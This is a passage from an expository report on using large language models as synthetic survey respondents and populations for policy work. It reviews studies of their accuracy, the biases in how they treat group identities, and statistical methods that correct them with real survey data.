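The national average is also not a reliable guide when someone applies the twins to a different population. In a city where 80% of residents are Democrats, real support for the tax would be 59%, but the twins' estimate would be 77%. Fitting AI-written health surveys to local totals carries the same risk.

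Verasight, a company that runs surveys of real people, found this pattern in its own tests. According to its *Synthetic Sampling Report IV*, Verasight's first synthetic samples came within four percentage points of the real figures on frequently asked political questions. When the results were broken down by subgroup, the gap between the synthetic and human samples averaged 10 points and reached 30 points for the smallest subgroups. Some of the largest gaps are probably noise in the human survey, since a percentage based on 30 people has a margin of error of about 18 points.

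### Which group differences the models exaggerate

A much larger test shows that the exaggeration is uneven. In *Large language models simulate intersectional synthetic identities*, Rennard and Xypolopoulos (2026) used 15 waves of Pew's American Trends Panel, conducted between 2017 and 2021. They described each group by one, two or three facts, such as "Black" and "Republican", about its members' age, gender, race, income, party, religion or education. For each question, they had a model spread 1,000 imaginary members of the group over the possible answers. In the main test, eight models produced 15.7 million sets of answer shares, and the researchers compared each set with the real answers of the same group if the group had at least 20 respondents.

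On a question about paying bills, 34% of the whole population worried a lot, compared with 12% of people earning $100,000 or more. Counting all three possible answers, 22% of the high earners would have had to change their answer to match the population. GPT-4o-mini's simulated high earners also worried less than the population, but the gap was two and a half times as large as the real one. On a question about jobs, real Hispanic respondents differed from the population by 23 points, but GPT-4o-mini gave simulated Hispanic respondents exactly the same answers as everyone else.

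The table shows the average distance between a group's answers and the whole population's, measured by total variation distance (TVD) in percentage points.

| Groups defined by | Real respondents | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Gender | 3.9 | 7.4 |
| Party | 7.1 | 13.0 |
| Race | 8.0 | 8.0 |
| Religion | 8.8 | 9.3 |

GPT-4o-mini nearly doubled the differences in opinion by gender and party, but barely changed the average differences by race and religion. It therefore misjudged which trait divided people most. Religion divided real respondents most on the majority of topics, and race did so on crime and the economy, but GPT-4o-mini put party first on 12 of the 15 topics.

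The average distance for race can be correct even when the answers for individual racial groups are wrong, because a model can shift a group's answers too far on one question and not far enough, or in the wrong direction, on another. This might help explain the large errors for Black adults in Pew's test, although Pew's twins had fuller profiles than these groups, which were each defined by one fact.

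### Testing whether a model uses two facts

Rennard and Xypolopoulos looked at the pattern of a model's errors to find out whether it uses both facts when given "Black" and "Republican". The answers alone can't show whether it does, because a model might use both and still be wrong.

Suppose a question has three possible answers, and a model makes these errors, in percentage points:

| | A lot | A little | Not at all |
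|---|---|---|---|
| Error for Black adults | +10 | −10 | 0 |
| Error for Republicans | 0 | +10 | −10 |
| Sum of the two | +10 | 0 | −10 |
| Error for Black Republicans | +1 | +9 | −10 |

The last row looks much more like the row for Republicans than like the sum of the two sets of errors. If the model had used both facts, it should have made both errors at once, and the row should have resembled the sum. The researchers measured the resemblance with cosine similarity, which is 1 when two sets of errors have the same pattern, whatever their size. The similarity is over 0.99 for party alone and 0.58 for the sum, so party alone is the better explanation.

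For GPT-4o-mini, a single fact was the better explanation in 78.4% of cases. The other seven models ranged from 75.3% to 81.2%, with GPT-5.5 at 79.1% and Claude Sonnet 5 at 77.8%.

The single-fact explanation has an unfair advantage because it gets two attempts, one for each fact, and the better one counts. To give these percentages a reference point, the researchers built artificial cases from GPT-4o-mini's real errors and its random variation between runs. A single fact still won 40.3% of the time when they combined both errors in full, and 84.3% of the time when they used only one. The observed 78.4% is about six-sevenths of the way from the first figure to the second.

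The margins were often small. Similarity was typically 0.96 for a single fact and 0.94 for the sum, and even an unrelated characteristic scored 0.84. The scores are close because the models also misjudge the average American, and that mistake is part of their error for every group, so the sum counts it twice. Correcting for this lowered GPT-4o-mini's figure to 73.6%, but the figures for the artificial cases shifted as well, and all eight models stayed at least four-fifths of the way towards using one fact.

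A second version of the test, which can also be run on people, avoids the problem by comparing how far each group's answers differ from the population's, without using errors. Among real respondents, the sum of both facts was the better explanation in 44.4% of cases. Random noise would have limited this figure to 49.3% even if the facts had combined by perfect addition. For GPT-4o-mini, the figure was 9.3%, and the maximum possible was 29.7%. This is the most convincing result in the study because the test applies the same rule to people and the model.

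In these surveys, the opinions of Black Republicans differed from the population's by roughly the difference for Black adults plus the difference for Republicans. The models failed to reproduce this additive pattern.

### Three facts, and which ones disappear

With three facts, the sum of all three was the best explanation in 7.8% to 10.0% of cases. In artificial data, that share would be 67.2% for a model that used all three and 6.6%, by chance, for one that didn't combine them. Two of the facts together gave the best explanation in 52% to 66% of cases, and a single fact did in about a third. Rennard and Xypolopoulos conclude that models have an "identity budget" of one or two facts.

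The fact the models kept was barely more likely than chance to be the one that mattered more to real people. They kept gender 12.5 percentage points more often than its real influence warranted, race 9.5 points less often and religion 5.0 points less often. They kept race too rarely even in the survey wave about racial issues. GPT-4o-mini mainly dropped minority identities. It kept "Black", "Hispanic", "Asian", "atheist" and "Jewish" about 20 points less often than it should have, and "White" 16 points more often.

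In two open models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, the neglect of race and religion probably comes from the text they learned from rather than from later training to avoid generalising about these subjects. Their developers also released the versions that preceded this kind of training, and those versions neglected race and religion about as much. Nobody outside the companies that make GPT-5.5 and Claude can run the same check on those models.

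Changing the prompt did not help either. Telling GPT-4o-mini to combine both facts or to reason step by step barely changed its result. For Claude Haiku 4.5, step-by-step reasoning raised the share of cases explained by one fact from 79.7% to 85.5%.

For a researcher who only needs accurate percentages, though, the dropped facts are the smaller problem. Adding up a model's own answers for the two single-fact groups was no more accurate than its direct answer for the pair, because the single-fact answers were already wrong. Addition worked very well with real single-group figures:

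share among A and B = share among A + share among B − share in the population

If 40% of the population, 50% of Black adults and 30% of Republicans give a particular answer, the estimate for Black Republicans is 50 + 30 − 40, or 40%. This rule had an average error of 6.2 points, measured by total variation distance, compared with 23.8 for GPT-4o-mini. The comparison somewhat favours the rule, because the figures for both larger groups included the Black Republicans in the survey. Even so, someone with separate survey results for each group may not need a language model to estimate the combined group's answers.

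### Whether variation within groups always shrinks

Rennard and Xypolopoulos also found that their simulated groups disagreed among themselves more than the real ones did, which seems to contradict Pew's result. The gap was roughly the difference between an 80–20 split and an even one.

The procedure probably explains much of the contrast. Rennard and Xypolopoulos had each model estimate the answers of 1,000 people at once, and cautious estimates spread the answers out. A digital twin answers for one person, and single answers can make a divided group look unanimous, as in the election simulations. When Rennard and Xypolopoulos switched to one person at a time for some models, the answers became more concentrated. So the loss of variation depends partly on how researchers ask, which gives them some chance of correcting it. However, models given two facts still relied mainly on one of them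 in every format the researchers tried.

### Party, rare groups and the order of the facts

In *Inference, Memory, or Stereotypes?*, Shor, Kennedy and Austin (2026) tested 18 models on 30 policy questions from the 2021 Cooperative Election Study, an American survey with over 17,000 respondents. Each model predicted respondents' positions from their characteristics.

The share of correct predictions can be misleading. If 90% of respondents agree on a question, a model that always predicts the majority view will be right 90% of the time. Shor and colleagues therefore also measured what share of that strategy's errors a model avoided. If 60% support a policy, always predicting support is wrong 40% of the time, so a model that is wrong 30% of the time avoids a quarter of the errors and scores 0.25. A model that does no better than always predicting the majority view scores zero.

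The models did better than random guessing, and larger ones generally did better than smaller ones, but Shor and colleagues judge the error rates too high for marketers or public officials. The models relied heavily on party on every issue, and there was much less evidence that they used other characteristics accurately. In Rennard and Xypolopoulos's data, party usually outweighed race and religion but was outweighed by age, education and income. Their surveys also covered subjects such as science and technology, where a model can rely less on party positions.

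The studies disagree about whether models are less accurate for rare groups. Shor and colleagues found that accuracy fell substantially for people such as Black Republicans. Rennard and Xypolopoulos at first found larger errors for rare combinations of traits too, but the difference disappeared when they allowed for the noise in small samples. A single wave of a major panel has only about 30 Black Republicans, so the survey's own percentage for them is uncertain. Models may therefore be no worse at simulating rare groups than common ones, but they are still hard to rely on where surveys have too few respondents, because their errors are large for all groups and a rare group has few real answers to check them against.

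For a policy user, the most awkward result is that the order of facts in the prompt can change the estimates. When Shor and colleagues reordered the facts about each respondent without changing the wording, some estimates of overall public support moved by 10 points or more. An ordinary margin of error doesn't include this uncertainty, and adding more synthetic respondents wouldn't reduce it, because their prompts would all list the facts in the same order. A researcher can measure it by repeating the simulation with the facts in several orders.

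### Varied lives and standard types

Opinion polls capture one moment, but pensions, childcare and training schemes depend on what happens to people over many years. *Evaluating the statistical realism of LLM-generated social science data* introduces *SSDataBench*, a benchmark that tests generated data both at one moment and over time. Four of its seven surveys follow the same people over time, including the British study Understanding Society and the China Family Panel Studies. The topics include marriage, income, health, abilities and attitudes. The table illustrates the five kinds of pattern with examples.

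| Pattern | Example of a question it answers |
|---|---|
| Distribution of one variable | What share of adults are divorced? |
| Association between two variables | How much healthier are people with higher incomes? |
| Prediction from several variables | How do age, education and sex together predict earnings? |
| Distribution of life sequences | How many people have a child before they marry, and how many afterwards? |
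| Association between sequences and other characteristics | Are people without a degree more likely to have the child first? |

A synthetic population can pass the first check and fail the later ones. Suppose 70% of people have married by age 40 and 70% have had a child. A model could match both figures by having the same 70% do both, always in that order. The real population might include many parents who never married and many married couples without children. A benefit for unmarried parents would then cost a lot in the real population but nothing in the synthetic one.

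The benchmark's main finding was that models with little information reduce people to a few types. This helps explain why associations can come out too strong. If nearly every synthetic graduate is healthy, married and well paid, then education, health, marriage and income will correlate more strongly than they do among real people, many of whom are successful in one respect and not in another. The correlations in Robinson's data are about twice as strong as the real ones, which is consistent with this explanation, although Robinson's models were given real people's profiles.

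Averaging more synthetic people won't restore the missing lives. It only gives a more precise estimate of how common each type is.

### Familiar questions and newer models

Synthetic respondents match real ones best on questions that pollsters ask often. Morris, Leff and Enns, in *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?*, report that a system called THESEUS came within 2.1 points of a real poll on Donald Trump's approval and within 1.8 points on which party people wanted in Congress, which is close enough for many purposes. On newer or less prominent questions, the error was as large as 12.8 points, perhaps because models have learned the usual answers to familiar questions from published polls. These larger errors matter because people commission surveys mainly to ask new questions.

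Research Live's *Synthetic surveys comparable to traditional research, finds study* reports more positive results from a team led by Michael Muthukrishna of the London School of Economics and Ben Warner, who is also at the synthetic-survey company Electric Twin. The team found that synthetic data could capture "central tendencies similar to real respondents". This finding concerns averages, which the other studies also found models reproduced best. The team also found that estimates of voting differed by 10 to 20 points between online platforms that survey real people, even with identical quotas and questions, so an error of 10 points is not unusual for a cheap survey.

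Elections test synthetic polls against results that no model can have seen. Verasight's *Did Synthetic "Polls" Beat Real Surveys in the 2026 Senate Elections?* reports that, across 14 races, the typical error on the margin between the parties was 8.3 points for synthetic polls and 6.4 for polling averages from the same day. Verasight sells human surveys, so its commercial interest is the opposite of Electric Twin's.

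Newer models have improved some of these results. On the same two waves of Pew's panel, GPT-5.5's errors were 34% to 38% smaller than GPT-4o-mini's. GPT-5.5 also neglected race somewhat less, but Claude Sonnet 5 did not improve in this respect. Neither model was better at combining facts, which suggests that general progress won't fix this by itself, but two models and two waves are too few to be sure. Morris and colleagues found that using newer models, combining several models and adding live news did not improve their digital twins' answers, and that some of these changes made the answers worse. Increasing the number of twins from 500 to 5,000 reduced the average error only from 6.8 points to 6.7.

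Even a recent model can produce too little variation when it is told how much there should be. In the hip fracture study, Momosaki and colleagues gave GPT-5.6 Sol the real average (15.9) and standard deviation (26.6) of a score for how independently patients could manage on admission. The patients it generated averaged 4.9, with a standard deviation of 11.7, and at least three-quarters of them scored zero. Gemini 3.8 Flash, given the same instructions, matched both figures exactly.

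## Using human data to choose, build and correct synthetic people

Newer models and extra instructions have not reliably made synthetic respondents more accurate. Several research groups have therefore used human data to choose which synthetic people to include, decide what attributes those people should have, and correct the results.

### Choosing personas from a large pool

*Population-Aligned Persona Generation for LLM-based Social Simulation* (Hu, Lian and colleagues, 2025), from Microsoft and several universities, begins with 136 million posts on Reddit, Twitter and blogs. The researchers removed short and promotional posts, then had Llama 3.3 70B clean the rest and keep those it rated harmless and rich in personal experience. For each author with at least six remaining posts, the model wrote a persona, a description of up to 100 words. A second round of AI scoring cut the number of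 personas from 219,711 to 160,409.

These traits come from what people wrote, which should limit the drift that occurs when a model invents a biography. Four annotators checked 210 of the personas against the original posts and judged 208 faithful. But frequent posters are not a random sample of the public, and filtering out harmful content skews the sample further. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that the filter can underrepresent adversity and social tension, which were also largely missing from the cheerful personas in the election study.

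To correct the mix of personas, Hu and colleagues had a language model answer a 50-item personality questionnaire as each persona, and compared the results with the answers of 1,015,341 real people. They then drew personas from the pool using a method they call importance sampling in the abstract on Microsoft's website. Each persona's probability of being drawn is proportional to how common its answers are among real people, divided by how common they are in the pool. For example, if the pool has too many extraverts, each extravert is less likely to be drawn.

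| | Low extraversion | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real people | 30% | 40% | 30% |
| Personas in the pool | 10% | 30% | 60% |
| Ratio | 3 | 1.33 | 0.5 |
| After importance sampling | 30% | 40% | 30% |
| After keeping the 70 personas with the highest ratios | 14% | 43% | 43% |

Each introvert is six times as likely to be drawn as each extravert. In a new set of 100, the ten introverts appear about three times each, so the shares are right but there are still only ten different introverts. If the pool had contained none, importance sampling could not have added any, and IPF has the same limitation.

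The last row of the table is closer to the procedure in the current version of the paper, which ranks the personas by this ratio and keeps the top 70%. In the example, that roughly halves the misfit. A second step, optimal transport, pairs the personas' answers with real people's so that the paired answers are as close as possible overall. Personas whose answers are close to their matches are more likely to enter the final set of 5,000. Unlike true importance sampling, these two steps don't guarantee a match even with an unlimited pool, so the evidence for them has to come from tests.

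The table shows the distance from real people's answers, averaged over four measures (lower is better).

| | Questionnaire used for matching | Three other questionnaires |
|---|---|---|
| Best existing set of personas | 0.383 | 0.337 |
| Random choice from the new pool | 0.263 | 0.239 |
| Aligned choice from the new pool | 0.186 | 0.226 |

Compared with a random choice, alignment reduced the distance by 29% on the questionnaire used for matching, but by only 5% on the held-out questionnaires, which covered grit, concern for the future and traits associated with firstborn children. Most of the advantage over existing personas on the held-out questionnaires therefore came from using real people's posts rather than the resampling.

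Alignment barely improved the correlations between traits. Even on the questionnaire used for matching, they were off by an average of 0.42 in the aligned set and 0.44 in a randomly chosen one, both very large errors for a correlation.

The choice of personas still mattered more than the choice of model. When Qwen2.5-72B answered as NVIDIA's Nemotron personas, the distance on the matching questionnaire was 0.46. Switching to GPT-5.5 reduced it to 0.39, while keeping Qwen2.5-72B and choosing personas at random from the new pool reduced it to 0.29.

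The reference data measure the "Big Five" personality traits of people from 223 countries and regions who chose to take an online test in English. They are not a representative sample of any country's population, and matching synthetic people to these data does not correct their incomes, jobs or political views. To use this method properly, a council would need individual answers from a representative local survey on questions related to its decision.

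For narrower groups, Hu and colleagues have a language model rewrite the most suitable personas. Their published prompt for Germany asks for someone with "typical views on family life", work-life balance and social welfare. If everyone in a population has typical views, it loses the variety the method was meant to provide. Annotators flagged only 9 of 210 rewritten personas for possible stereotyping, but they judged each persona separately, which can't show whether the whole set has become too uniform.

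### Building personas from published research

A personality test also can't show which traits matter for a particular question. In *MetaPersona*, Ye, Li and colleagues (2026) look for those traits in published social science. They used GPT-5.2 to identify 11,638 studies of human attitudes and behaviour, and to extract the variables and the reported links between them from each title and abstract. One such link is that people who question their first intuition, as measured by tests of cognitive reflection, are better at recognising false news.

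Given a new question, the method works in five steps:

1. It finds 100 related studies, and a language model selects the 20 most relevant.
2. It merges variables that mean the same thing and maps the links from demographics to psychological attributes, and from those attributes to the outcome.
3. It keeps the attributes with the most links, three in the published tests.
4. It takes each person's demographics from a real individual record, so the combinations are realistic.
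5. It draws the three attributes for each person from distributions that depend on the demographics, using a copula to link the attributes to each other.

A language model then answers the question as each persona. The fifth step needs no language model, so building a population cost at most $0.25 in the tests, while having GPT-5.2 write life stories cost $8.52 to $27.68.

The research literature only partly determines the result. The third step counts links, so it favours attributes that researchers study often over those with the largest effects. Most abstracts give only the direction of a relationship, so GPT-5.2 guessed the strength in those cases. It also guessed the shape of each attribute's distribution. In the minibus example, the literature would show that older people are less likely to have a car, but the model might still have to guess the odds ratio.

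Ye and colleagues tested the method on three surveys. The first asked 1,000 people whether 20 headlines were real or fake, the second asked 2,915 people whether their government should reduce income differences, and the third asked 2,000 software developers about AI tools. Each persona had the demographics of a real respondent. The table shows the Wasserstein distance between the synthetic and real answers. These distances can be compared only within a survey.

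| | Demographics only | Life story | Attributes guessed by the model | MetaPersona |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Headlines, GPT-5.2 | 0.248 | 0.303 | 0.257 | **0.118** |
| Headlines, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.153 | 0.172 | 0.151 | **0.065** |
| Headlines, DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.225 | 0.199 | 0.257 | **0.045** |
| Income differences, GPT-5.2 | 0.583 | 0.627 | **0.570** | 0.642 |
| Income differences, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.416 | 0.444 | **0.360** | 0.524 |
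| Income differences, DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.630 | 0.371 | 0.774 | **0.364** |
| AI tools, GPT-5.2 | 0.808 | 0.863 | 0.871 | **0.616** |
| AI tools, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.931 | 0.900 | **0.736** | 0.763 |
| AI tools, DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.477 | 0.773 | 0.605 | **0.466** |

MetaPersona was clearly best on the headlines. GPT-5.2's personas built from demographics alone judged about five more headlines correctly than real people did, probably because the model itself recognises fake news. MetaPersona reduced this excess to about 2.4 headlines. Giving a persona a low score for cognitive reflection may stop the model from using its own knowledge.

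On income differences, MetaPersona was the worst of the four methods with GPT-5.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5, and the best by only a small margin with DeepSeek-V3.2. It did better at predicting individual answers, with the lowest average error in eight of the nine comparisons. The exception was income differences with GPT-5.2, where demographics alone gave the lowest error.

The largest gain is also the hardest to explain. Ye and colleagues scored how closely the personas' views on AI tools matched those of the corresponding developers, with 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. GPT-5.2 scored 0.06 with demographics alone, 0.07 with guessed attributes and 0.32 with MetaPersona. MetaPersona draws its attributes from the developer's demographics, so they contain no new information about that developer. The attributes may have helped GPT-5.2 make better use of the demographics, but Ye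 and colleagues didn't test this.

MetaPersona's effect on correlations was inconsistent. Among real developers, the correlation between seniority and enthusiasm for AI tools was only 0.04. With DeepSeek-V3.2, it was 0.58 using demographics alone, 0.32 using attributes the model had guessed, and 0.13 using MetaPersona. The correlation between cognitive reflection and judging headlines was 0.31 among real people. With MetaPersona, it was 0.29 for GPT-5.2 but almost disappeared for the other two models. DeepSeek-V3.2 came closer to the human figure with attributes it had guessed (0.42) than with MetaPersona's (0.05).

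The method needs individual demographic records and many published studies on the question, but not a new survey. A council asking about its own minibus is unlikely to find 20 relevant studies. Because no step compares the simulated answers with real ones, the overall level can still be wrong, as it was for the headlines.

### Correcting the total with a paired sample

Researchers can directly measure the error in a simulation's overall level by surveying a small sample of people and simulating the same people's answers. Suppose a city wants to know how many residents support a congestion charge. In a simulation of the whole population, 62% do. The city then surveys 500 randomly chosen residents, of whom 51% support the charge, and simulates the same 500 people, of whom 60% support it. The simulation was 9 points too high for these people, so the corrected figure for the city is 62 − 9, or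 53%.

The same sum can be written as 51 + (62 − 60), the survey result plus a small adjustment. The adjustment is positive because, according to the simulation, the 500 people were slightly less supportive than the city as a whole. The 9-point error cancels out in the subtraction. Statisticians call the method prediction-powered inference or rectification. Wei and Zhu (2026), in *Using AI Predictions to Augment Rather Than Replace Surveys*, trace it to an older survey technique called the difference estimator.

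The 2-point adjustment is valid only if the simulated population has the right mix of people, because it corrects only wrong answers. If the simulated figure is 62% because the synthetic population has too many graduates, the correction adds that error to the survey result. Wei and Zhu avoided most of this problem by using over three million real census survey records instead of synthetic people.

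### Why a poor simulation adds nothing

The corrected figure can also be less precise than the survey alone. Suppose the simulation is wrong about 35% of the 500 people: 22% are simulated supporters who actually oppose the charge, and 13% are simulated opponents who support it. The variance of these errors is the share that are wrong minus the square of the average error, and the 95% margin follows from it:

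corrected figure: 0.35 − 0.09² = 0.342, so the margin is 1.96 × √(0.342 ÷ 500) = 5.1 points

survey alone: 0.51 × 0.49 = 0.250, so the margin is 1.96 × √(0.250 ÷ 500) = 4.4 points

The city would have done better to ignore the simulation. With these averages, the correction improves precision only if fewer than about 26% of the individual predictions are wrong.

A simulation that gives everyone the same answer adds nothing to the survey result. If every simulated resident supported the charge, the corrected estimate would be 100 − 49 = 51%, the same as the survey result. The same is true if every simulated resident gives the accurate average answer. A useful simulation has to distinguish supporters from opponents, and the near-unanimous groups in Pew's test show that models can do this badly.

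Ye and Yoganarasimhan (2026), in *Rectification Difficulty and Optimal Sample Allocation in LLM-Augmented Surveys*, describe a version that reduces the influence of a weak simulation:

estimate = survey result + w × (full simulation − simulation of the people surveyed)

The best weight w is the covariance between the real and simulated answers divided by the variance of the simulated answers, restricted to the range 0 to 1. In the example, 38% of the 500 people are supporters in both their real and simulated answers. The covariance is 0.38 − 0.51 × 0.60, or 0.074, and the variance of the simulated answers is 0.60 × 0.40, or 0.24, so w is 0.31. The estimate becomes 51.6%, with a margin of 4.2 points, which is as precise as a survey of about 550 people.

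If the simulated answers are unrelated to the real ones, w is zero and the survey result doesn't change. A bad simulation therefore does no harm, apart from a small error that comes from estimating w with the same 500 answers. But the gain grows slowly as the simulation improves. A correlation of 0.3 between real and simulated answers is equivalent to having about 10% more respondents, and a correlation of 0.5 is equivalent to having 33% more.

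### How much the correction gains in practice

Krsteski, Russo and colleagues (2025), in *Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data*, tested the correction with 100 human answers on three questions: how many calories Americans had eaten the previous day, whether they lived better than their parents had, and how well Supreme Court justices kept politics out of their decisions. GPT-4o mini and three small open models simulated the other respondents. When the models were given only demographics, the uncorrected averages were off by 56% of the true value. The full correction reduced this error to 11%, but gave less precise results than the 100 human answers alone. The tuned weight reduced the error to 4% and improved precision by as much as four extra respondents would have.

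Most of that improvement came from the survey rather than the simulation. The best weights on the simulated answers averaged between 0.05 and 0.3, so the final estimates were mainly the average of 100 real answers. Krsteski and colleagues got their largest gain, equivalent to 14 extra respondents, on the calorie question, where the personas drew on what the same people had eaten on an earlier day.

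Ye and Yoganarasimhan found that the best weight was often zero. It was zero for 26 of 68 questions that GPT-4o answered as digital twins of about 2,000 people, and for 40 of 133 questions from the 2024 Cooperative Election Study with Gemini 2.5 Flash. On average, the tuned correction reduced the squared error by only 3.6% in the first set and 1.5% in the second.

Moving interviews between questions helped more. Ye and Yoganarasimhan used earlier surveys to predict which questions the model would simulate poorly and assigned more respondents to those. Together with the correction, this reduced the squared error by 11.4% and 10.5%. Some of this gain could probably be had without a language model, because questions on which people disagree more need more respondents anyway.

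Wei and Zhu tested the correction on 83 questions from two American surveys, one about opinions and one about health. The language models they tested included GPT-5-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3, and the best results were equivalent to adding 2.8% more respondents to the opinion survey and 2.6% more to the health survey. Conventional statistical models trained on earlier rounds of the same surveys achieved 7.5% for opinions and 12.2% for health. In the opinion survey, which had 3,544 respondents, these gains equal about 100 extra interviews for the language models and 270 for the conventional models.

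A language model is more useful for a new question, which has no earlier rounds to train on. GPT-5-mini predicted how people rated their own health about as accurately as a conventional model trained on 1,000 real answers. Researchers can also train a language model on some of the answers they collect, but they need different answers for the correction, because a model looks more accurate than it is on answers it has already seen. Krsteski and colleagues divided 1,000 answers between the two uses and got the lowest error with 200 for training and 800 for correction.

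### Errors that remain after correction

The correction assumes that the people surveyed are representative. If supporters of the congestion charge are more willing to answer surveys, the corrected figure will be too high, whatever the simulation predicts. Wei and Zhu note that the method does not by itself correct for nonresponse or for a survey that misses part of the population.

It also applies only to the quantity that the survey measured. A 9-point error across the whole city might be 20 points among drivers and zero among everyone else, so subtracting 9 points from both groups would make the second group's estimate wrong. Krsteski and colleagues found that adjusting everyone in the calorie data to the corrected national average reduced the error for men from 13.9% to 8.7% but raised it for women from 4.6% to 7.3%. Correcting each group separately requires enough real answers from each,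 which small groups rarely have.

The correction changes the estimate but not the synthetic people. The city's estimate is now 53%, or 51.6% with the tuned weight, but 62% of its simulated residents still support the charge. If the city uses those residents to simulate traffic or a referendum, the simulation will have the original error.

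## Policy use: from counting people to predicting their response

A policy analyst may want to know how many people have some combination of characteristics, what those people think, or what they would do if a policy changed. A synthetic population can supply a number for each question, but trusting each number requires quite different evidence, even though all three look equally authoritative.

| Question | Example from the minibus town | Evidence that would support an answer |
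|---|---|---|
| How many people are there? | How many over-65s have no car? | An official table of age by car ownership, or a survey that records both |
| What do they think? | Do they like the idea of a free transport pass? | Answers from a representative sample of those people |
| What would they do? | Would they apply for the pass, and would they travel more? | A trial that offers the pass to some eligible people and not others, or results from a similar scheme elsewhere |

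Good evidence on one question doesn't carry over to the others. Nearly all the older residents might approve of the pass, while fewer than half apply because the bus doesn't go to the clinic. The question about behaviour is the hardest because it compares what residents do with the pass and without it, and each resident experiences only one of those situations. Even the number of applicants doesn't fully answer it, because someone who already takes the bus every day will save money with a pass but may not travel any more.

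### A transport pass in a town of 1,000 adults

Suppose a council asks two consultants how many people would use a free pass for over-65s without a car. Each builds a synthetic population of 1,000 adults, with exactly 300 over 65 and 200 without a car.

In the first population, 60 people are eligible and 40% of them take up the pass, so the council needs 24 passes. In the second, 111 are eligible and 70% take it up, so the council needs 78. Both populations match every published total, and the totals contain no information about take-up.

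The count and the behaviour contribute about equally to the gap, since 111 is 1.85 times 60 and 70% is 1.75 times 40%. Even if the council found an official table showing that 111 people were eligible, the answer could still be from 44 to 78.

The pass could also change how many people qualify, because it gives the 189 older people who own a car a small reason to give it up. If 5% of them did, about nine more people would qualify. A synthetic population built from last year's census describes the town before people knew about the pass, so it would not include this change.

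### Why more records don't narrow the range

The first consultant might offer to generate a million records instead of 1,000. If the consultant's model assumes that age and car ownership are independent, 1,000 random records give a 95% interval of about 45 to 75 eligible people per 1,000 adults. A million records narrow the interval to between 59.5 and 60.5. The true figure of 111 is outside both intervals, because generating more records reduces sampling error but doesn't correct the independence assumption.

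Madden (2025), in *Evaluating the Use of Large Language Models as Synthetic Social Agents*, warns that intervals calculated from synthetic samples can be too narrow because a model's answers may differ systematically from real people's. She recommends a method that uses human data to limit how many simulated answers an analyst can count. In the minibus town, the limit would be about 80 records, because an interval calculated from more would exclude 111. The council would need some real data to work out this limit.

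Reporting the result for several plausible populations is more useful. The table shows the number of passes for three strengths of association between being over 65 and having no car, and for two take-up rates.

| Odds ratio | Eligible people | Passes at 40% take-up | Passes at 70% take-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (independence) | 60 | 24 | 42 |
| 4 (regional survey) | 111 | 44 | 78 |
| 10 (exaggerated association) | 142 | 57 | 99 |

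If the council can afford 100 passes, it can go ahead, because every figure in the table is below 100. If it can afford only 50, half the results are over budget, which a single estimate of 44 would not have shown, and the council needs better information before it decides.

The alternative populations have to differ in their assumptions. Twenty runs of one prompt aren't enough, because they can all share an error, as they did in Newcastle, where every run had too many couples. Different language models can share errors too, so at least one population should use associations from a real survey. The range of results is not a confidence interval, because nobody knows how likely each population is.

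Sometimes the missing number is easy to measure. If the council phoned a random 100 of its 300 older residents and all of them answered, it could estimate the number of eligible people to within about 23. An estimate near 111 would rule out both 60 and 142.

### Echo: testing a message before publication

Singapore's government technology agency, GovTech, uses AI personas to look for problems in announcements. Its September 2026 article *Before It Goes Public* describes an app called Echo. A public officer pastes in a draft, and personas with different Singaporean profiles respond. GovTech based the personas on transcripts of real focus groups. Echo also reviews pictures, which can cause as much trouble as words. In 2021, the British government withdrew a lockdown poster that showed women cleaning, teaching and looking after children while the only man sat on a sofa.

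GovTech tried Echo on a sample announcement of $2 billion in extra funding to help employers raise the pay of lower-wage workers. A persona of a small-business owner objected to the cost, the regulatory burden and the effect on staffing. Another persona, a "critical intellectual", asked what would have changed once the three years of funding ended. Clearer wording might answer the business owner's objections, but the second persona's objection is to the policy itself.

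This example shows how the app works but doesn't test its accuracy. The business owner's concerns match those that employers had raised in earlier focus groups, but the personas are built from such transcripts, so the match isn't independent evidence. A stricter test would run Echo on old drafts and count how many of the objections raised in later focus groups it predicted. Missed objections would matter most, because an officer who sees no objections may be falsely reassured.

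GovTech describes the app's output as "hypotheses, not conclusions" and wants officers to run better focus groups, not fewer. For that purpose, the personas don't have to represent the population in the right proportions. An objection from Echo is worth considering whether 2% or 40% of Singaporeans would share it. The proportions would matter if someone reported that five of eight personas disliked a policy and treated this as a poll.

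### Seventy survey experiments

The best evidence that language models can predict people's responses comes from survey experiments. In these experiments, researchers randomly assign participants to read different texts, ask everyone the same questions, and treat the difference between the groups' answers as the effect of the text.

*Large language models can predict results of social science experiments* (Ashokkumar and colleagues, 2026) collected 70 social science experiments, with 469 effects and 119,330 participants. All were preregistered and used nationally representative American samples. The researchers had GPT-4 simulate how participants would respond to each text, then compared its answers across the groups to predict each effect. The predicted effects correlated strongly with the real ones and were about as accurate as pooled human forecasts. An earlier version of the study, *Predicting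 Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models* (Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues), reported a correlation of 0.85.

Memorization can't easily explain this, because the correlation remained high for experiments that nobody had published or posted before GPT-4's training cutoff. Some open models also did well.

However, the predicted effects were too large. In a commentary on the study, Steve Bickley, an economist at Queensland University of Technology, says they were exaggerated by a factor of about two. If three letters raise take-up of the pass by 1, 2 and 4 percentage points and a model predicts 2, 4 and 8, the correlation is still perfect. The council would choose the right letter but expect twice as many extra applicants as it gets. Halving the predictions would correct this only if the model exaggerates the effects of bus-pass letters by the same factor.

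Bickley also reports that combining GPT-4's predictions with human forecasts was more accurate than using either alone. A possible explanation is that people and GPT-4 make partly different mistakes, so averaging cancels some of them.

GPT-4 was less accurate on a second set of 15 megastudies, which are large studies that test many interventions at once. Its predictions correlated with their 606 effects about as well as pooled expert forecasts did, so the effects were hard for people to predict too.

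### How closely a survey experiment resembles a policy

Some policy decisions depend on something very similar to what survey experiments measure. For example, a council choosing between two letters about the pass wants to know how people react to a text. Ashokkumar and colleagues tested uses of this kind, including pilot testing and choosing between interventions.

A typical survey experiment does not measure how residents would respond to the pass itself. Participants answer soon after reading, and saying that they would apply takes no effort. Real residents have to fill in a form, prove that they have no car and find a bus that goes where they want. They may forget about the letter, or apply because a neighbour did. If many people get passes, the buses may fill up and put others off.

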